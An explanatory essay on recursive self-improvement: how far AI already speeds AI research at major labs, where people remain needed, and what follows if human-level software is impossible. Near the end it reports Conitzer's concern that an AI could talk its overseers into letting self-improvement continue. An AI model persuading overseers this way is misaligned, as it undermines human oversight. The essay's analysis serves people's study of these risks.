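OpenAI and Google have published figures that mostly describe parts of the AI development loop rather than its overall speed. OpenAI reported that coding tools' share of its research computing grew a hundredfold within six months, which shows how quickly its staff adopted them. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. But the figure measures how much computing the tools use, and an increase in that doesn't prove that research has sped up proportionately.

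Google's AlphaEvolve results show cause and effect more clearly, because engineers could directly measure the 1% saving in Gemini's training time. The gains are also much smaller than the acceleration METR found at Anthropic. The results date from 2025 and cover only one system, so they don't show how much all of Google's AI tools now contribute together.

Naam estimates that the real tasks models could do reliably at both companies were only minutes long, which suggests a reason for caution. Automating thousands of short tasks can still save a lot of time, but someone has to divide the project into those tasks and combine the results.

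In a December 2025 post, OpenAI also described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

### What do people still do?

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in research taste, which includes choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising when an approach has failed. Evidence from other tests mostly supports this.

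AI does very well when people define the problem and supply a reliable measure of success, as they did in the speed-up test and the experiment with weak supervisors. Claude is also getting better at working with less guidance. Anthropic reports that on the most open-ended coding problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the debugging setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days.

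People still chose these problems, and another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. Claude does less well at choosing what to try next, since it rarely made a better choice than researchers who had already chosen well.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes another experiment from summer 2026, in which agents attempted whole research projects. The experimenters took questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and interpret the results, and the original researchers graded their work. The agents could do the engineering but did badly at nearly everything else. They used feedback poorly and kept following approaches that had obviously failed.

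People also check the work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that about half the bug fixes by recent agents that passed a benchmark's automatic tests weren't good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. Anthropic now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. The company also uses Claude to review code, and estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website.

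Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research without good research taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible when testing an idea takes little compute, but choosing well matters more when each experiment needs thousands of chips. If agents propose 1,000 experiments and the company has enough compute to run 50, choosing those 50 slightly better may help more than another 1,000 proposals. Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

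Taste may also be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Anthropic gives explaining jokes as an earlier example. The rise from 51% to 64% on wrong turns is some evidence for this, but the agents that attempted the NeurIPS questions still fell far short.

### What is the "self" that improves?

Salvaggio's main objection is that none of this amounts to *self*-improvement. Models improve most at tasks like mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and METR's measure relies on benchmarks of much the same kind. It doesn't follow that models are improving at the other things self-improvement would require.

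Salvaggio also doubts that many copies of one model could keep making progress by themselves. Unless something brings in new information, Salvaggio expects that agents with the same training will tend to choose the same tasks and repeat the same mistakes, much as a microphone near its own speaker picks up its own sound and amplifies it into a howl.

Anthropic doesn't claim to have a closed loop, though this would be a good objection if it did. Its staff choose the directions, its experiments bring in new data, and its people and models work together on the next model. The whole company improves, including its software, and better models do speed up its research, even with people involved.

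Other critics focus on Anthropic's incentives. Tom's Hardware points out that the June figures came out days after the company filed to go public. Rapid self-improvement makes an AI company look valuable as well as dangerous, so Anthropic's warnings aren't straightforwardly against its interests. METR's assessment only partly addresses this worry, because Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

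### Does the loop need human-level software?

Anthropic's models already speed up the development of their successors, so a partial self-improvement loop exists. Whether this counts against the necessity claim depends on whether those models are human-level. Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks think current language models are, which would mean the loop already includes human-level software. But the models can't retain what they learn from a project, and they keep following approaches that have obviously failed, so they don't match people across the general range of cognitive tasks. If those weaknesses mean they aren't human-level, a partial loop can work without human-level software and produce gains much larger than AlphaEvolve's 1%.

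Nobody has shown AI improving itself without people. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life" that it might soon. Forecasts differ widely. In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was "a couple of months away", according to Salvaggio, who doubts that current methods lead there at all.

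To improve itself without people, AI would have to take over choosing research problems and judging results. It might learn to do this only for AI research, using experiments on models as feedback, and remain poor at much else. Or good research judgement might require the same general understanding that people use in everything they do. We can't tell which is right from Anthropic's evidence, because people there still make those decisions.

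## What remains of recursive self-improvement if human-level software is impossible?

AI already speeds up AI research, so no argument against human-level software can rule out a partial loop, in which people still do at least one necessary step. But an intelligence explosion in software becomes impossible by definition. Which outcomes are possible between these extremes depends on why human-level software is impossible.

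### If thought uses physics that computers can't reproduce

Even if Penrose is right that brains use an uncomputable process, software could still improve itself without human help, provided AI research doesn't need that process. If machines fail only at odd statements about themselves, as in Lucas's argument, software could do all the research. If people need the process to understand anything, as Penrose thinks, software would probably be unable to do some part of the research, though evidently it can prove theorems.

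Engineers, perhaps with help from ordinary AI, might still build devices that use the same physics as the brain. Selmer Bringsjord, commenting on Chalmers's paper, argued that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence, because a machine in one computational class can't create a machine in a higher one. Chalmers replied that computational class is a poor measure of intelligence. If all brains are computable, then mice, apes and Einstein belong to the same class, and there is no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it.

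Self-improvement with such devices would be slower than with software, because manufacturing each one lengthens what Ord calls the generation time. If each generation of devices took two years and was 10% more intelligent than the last, a hundredfold gain would take 49 generations, or 98 years.

### If the problem is computable but intractable

A human brain produces human-level intelligence in real time on 20 watts, so some physical system can do it quickly. Human-level software would be far too slow on conventional computers only if the brain did something that takes them exponentially longer. The obvious candidate is quantum computation, and in that case a large enough quantum computer might be able to run the software fast enough.

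Alternatively, the program might run quickly but be intractable to find, as van Rooij and colleagues claim. Their theorem applies to AI systems doing the research as much as to humans, so a partial loop wouldn't get around it. If the search takes 2^200 trials and AI makes it a thousand times faster, it would still take as long as about 2^190 trials at the original speed.

A closed loop might survive even then, because AI research may be much easier to learn than human behaviour as a whole.

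### If people can't find the design

If human-level software is impossible only in practice, recursive self-improvement could make it possible. Suppose human researchers would need a thousand years to find a design. If a partial self-improvement loop made research a hundred times faster, the search would take ten years. Human-level software would then be a result of recursive self-improvement rather than its starting point.

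Artificial evolution and machine learning both involve much trial and error, which AI can do in bulk. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers know trying many things is one way to stumble on a good idea.

Conitzer also ran a small test. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system in a single prompt to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that made it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power it had. The test is good evidence that AI can carry out the steps of building a model, but it isn't evidence that AI can find a design people would miss.

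Trying many things helps only if the AI can recognise a good result. A researcher at a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that there is a "bootstrapping level" for self-improvement, and that one threshold is whether a model can rank its own answers. Sceptics in the same interviews thought that, without fundamental breakthroughs, a loop with no people in it would get stuck on designs that no small change improves. If they are right, the loop could stall before it found a better design.

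Either outcome would be evidence about whether human-level software is possible. If AI did most of the research for decades and software still couldn't match people, that would be a better reason for doubt than the failure of human researchers alone, because a much larger search would have failed.

### If it costs too much for now

High costs only delay recursive self-improvement, as long as they keep falling. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI that matches expert researchers and costs about as much to run as today's systems. They estimate that one leading developer's computers could then do the work of at least millions of top researchers. If each automated researcher cost a thousand times as much to run, the same computers could do the work of only thousands, which is roughly how many researchers the leading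 companies employ now.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, with better hardware contributing a factor of about 1.5 and better algorithms a factor of about 3. At that rate, a thousandfold reduction takes five years. With the hardware gains alone, it would take about 17 years. A partial loop would probably shorten the wait, since AI can speed up the search for better algorithms more easily than the rest of the work.

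### If software matches people in some abilities but never in all

If human-level software is impossible, recursive self-improvement depends on whether software can still master AI research. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and because the companies have unmatched data on how they do it. Recursive self-improvement could then come from a system that is better than anyone at AI research but poor at most other jobs.

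Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that such a loop needn't become good at anything else. Models get good at what they practise, and for most jobs nobody has recorded the work. There is plenty of advice on how to run a company, but learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because some of the data won't exist until customers react to a real product. A loop confined to a data centre might keep raising its test scores without becoming more useful outside it.

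One answer is that the loop could produce a better learner. An AI that needed no more experience than a student does could become a chemist soon after it gained access to a laboratory. Reed replies that automated researchers couldn't tell which way of learning was best without testing them on varied real problems. This is a serious difficulty for an isolated loop, but companies can get real problems by selling their models, and Reed expects them to. His argument therefore supports a delay before AI becomes general, but the claim that it never will also requires a reason why some abilities would stay out of reach even with practice.

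It is also unclear whether a system could be so lopsided. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, current AI is getting better at many tasks at once rather than becoming superhuman at a few, although its recent results in mathematics are an exception. Chalmers suggests the best path to intelligence may be through general intelligence. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that models improve themselves poorly while they are uneven, because they get stuck in areas where they lack competence. If so, a system with large permanent gaps would also fail at some part of AI research, and people would have to stay involved.

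If the self-improvement loop did close, Chalmers expects that any explosion would be as limited as the systems in it. AI might far surpass people in programming and mathematics but never match them at, say, raising children. That wouldn't be a full intelligence explosion, but it could still be dangerous, because Chan and colleagues think hacking is one of the narrow fields in which AI could become superhuman early.

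### Outcomes under each answer

| Answer | Partial loop | Closed loop | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level software is possible | Yes | Yes, if the software can replace expert researchers | Possible, if the gains don't fade |
| Thought uses uncomputable physics | Yes | Only if AI research doesn't need that physics | Not in software, but possible with devices that use the physics |
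| The problem is intractable | Yes | Only if AI research is easier than matching people in general | Not in software, but perhaps on quantum computers if the difficulty is in running the program |
| People can't find the design | Yes | Possible, if a partial loop finds it or AI research needs less | Possible, if a partial loop finds the design |
| It costs too much for now | Yes | Later | Possible later |
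| Software matches some abilities, never all | Yes | Yes, if AI research is one of them | Only in those abilities |

### How far could people and machines get together?

If software can never do some part of AI research, people can keep doing that part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement by AI agents, people and automated evaluators working together. It warns that AI doing a larger share of the work doesn't by itself show that improvements are leading to further improvements.

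Tadepalli's growth model gives a limit on what a team like this could do. Let *L* be the amount of human research labour, and let *h* be the share of research tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour, the team's research capacity can't exceed

*L* × *h*^(−1/(1−*σ*)).

The number *σ* measures how far doing more of one task makes up for doing too little of another. If *σ* is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for a shortfall in another, and a team in which people have to do 10% of the tasks can do at most ten times as much research as the people could alone. With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times.

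If *h* never changes, progress can speed up enormously but eventually slows, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the team can't grow past its limit. But *h* might keep shrinking, from 10% to 4% to 1.6% and so on. In Tadepalli's model it never reaches zero, so AI never does all of the research, but progress can still accelerate without end if *h* shrinks fast enough and AI's efficiency also improves fast enough. A sceptic therefore has to argue that there is a fixed share of the work that AI can never take over, not just that people will always have something to do.

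People might also stay involved in AI self-improvement without limiting it much. Conitzer asks whether it would count as recursive self-improvement if AI did everything except supply its own hardware and approve its own proposals. He worries that the people approving the proposals might no longer understand them, and might let the process continue because the AI argues that it is safe.

### Could people improve themselves instead?

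Chalmers mentions another route, which is to make people more intelligent with drugs, surgery, gene editing or brain implants. This wouldn't require human-level software, and the enhanced people could then find better enhancements. The essay *The Biointelligence Explosion* predicts that people will edit their own genes in a "positive feedback loop of cognitive enhancement".

The main problem is how long each generation takes. If gene editing made each generation of children 10% more intelligent than their parents, and a generation took 25 years, the same 49 generations would take 1,225 years. The essay suggests that adults could grow new brain cells, which would be much faster if it worked. Implants might be faster too, since engineers could replace them without waiting for anyone to grow up.

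The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that human intelligence is already rising. IQ scores have gone up by about three points a decade, a trend called the Flynn effect. Chalmers calculates that at that rate they would rise only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people cleverer than anyone alive today but not a superintelligence.

Chalmers expects brain enhancement to be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because neurons are slow and the brain's structure may limit how far it can improve. He thinks non-biological systems would then take over. If human-level software is impossible, those systems would have to be some other kind of machine.

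### Which disagreement matters more?

Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.9 chance that human-level software is feasible, including that someone finds the program, and a 0.3 chance of an intelligence explosion if it is. These numbers are only for illustration. The chance of an explosion in software is then

0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27.

If a critic persuades them to lower the first number from 0.9 to 0.5, the result falls from 0.27 to 0.15. Lowering the second number from 0.3 to 0.1 instead would reduce the result to 0.09. That change is half as large but has more effect, because it divides the result by 3 rather than 1.8.

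For changes of equal size, the smaller of the two numbers matters more:

| Chance of feasibility | Chance of explosion if feasible | Product | With feasibility 0.1 lower | With explosion 0.1 lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Someone who is nearly sure that human-level software is feasible should therefore focus on whether the gains from self-improvement would compound. If they instead think such software is unlikely to be feasible, but would almost certainly lead to an intelligence explosion if it were, they should look harder at the arguments about minds and programs.

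The two numbers aren't independent. Someone who comes to think human-level software is very hard to find will probably also expect the next improvements to be hard to find. If both numbers fall to 0.5 and 0.1 respectively, their product is only 0.05.

The product also leaves out intelligence explosions outside software. If there is a 0.5 chance that human-level software is infeasible, and a 0.05 chance that other devices or enhanced brains would produce an explosion in that case, these explosions add 0.025 to the total probability. Someone certain that human-level software is impossible would still have a 0.05 chance of an explosion to account for.
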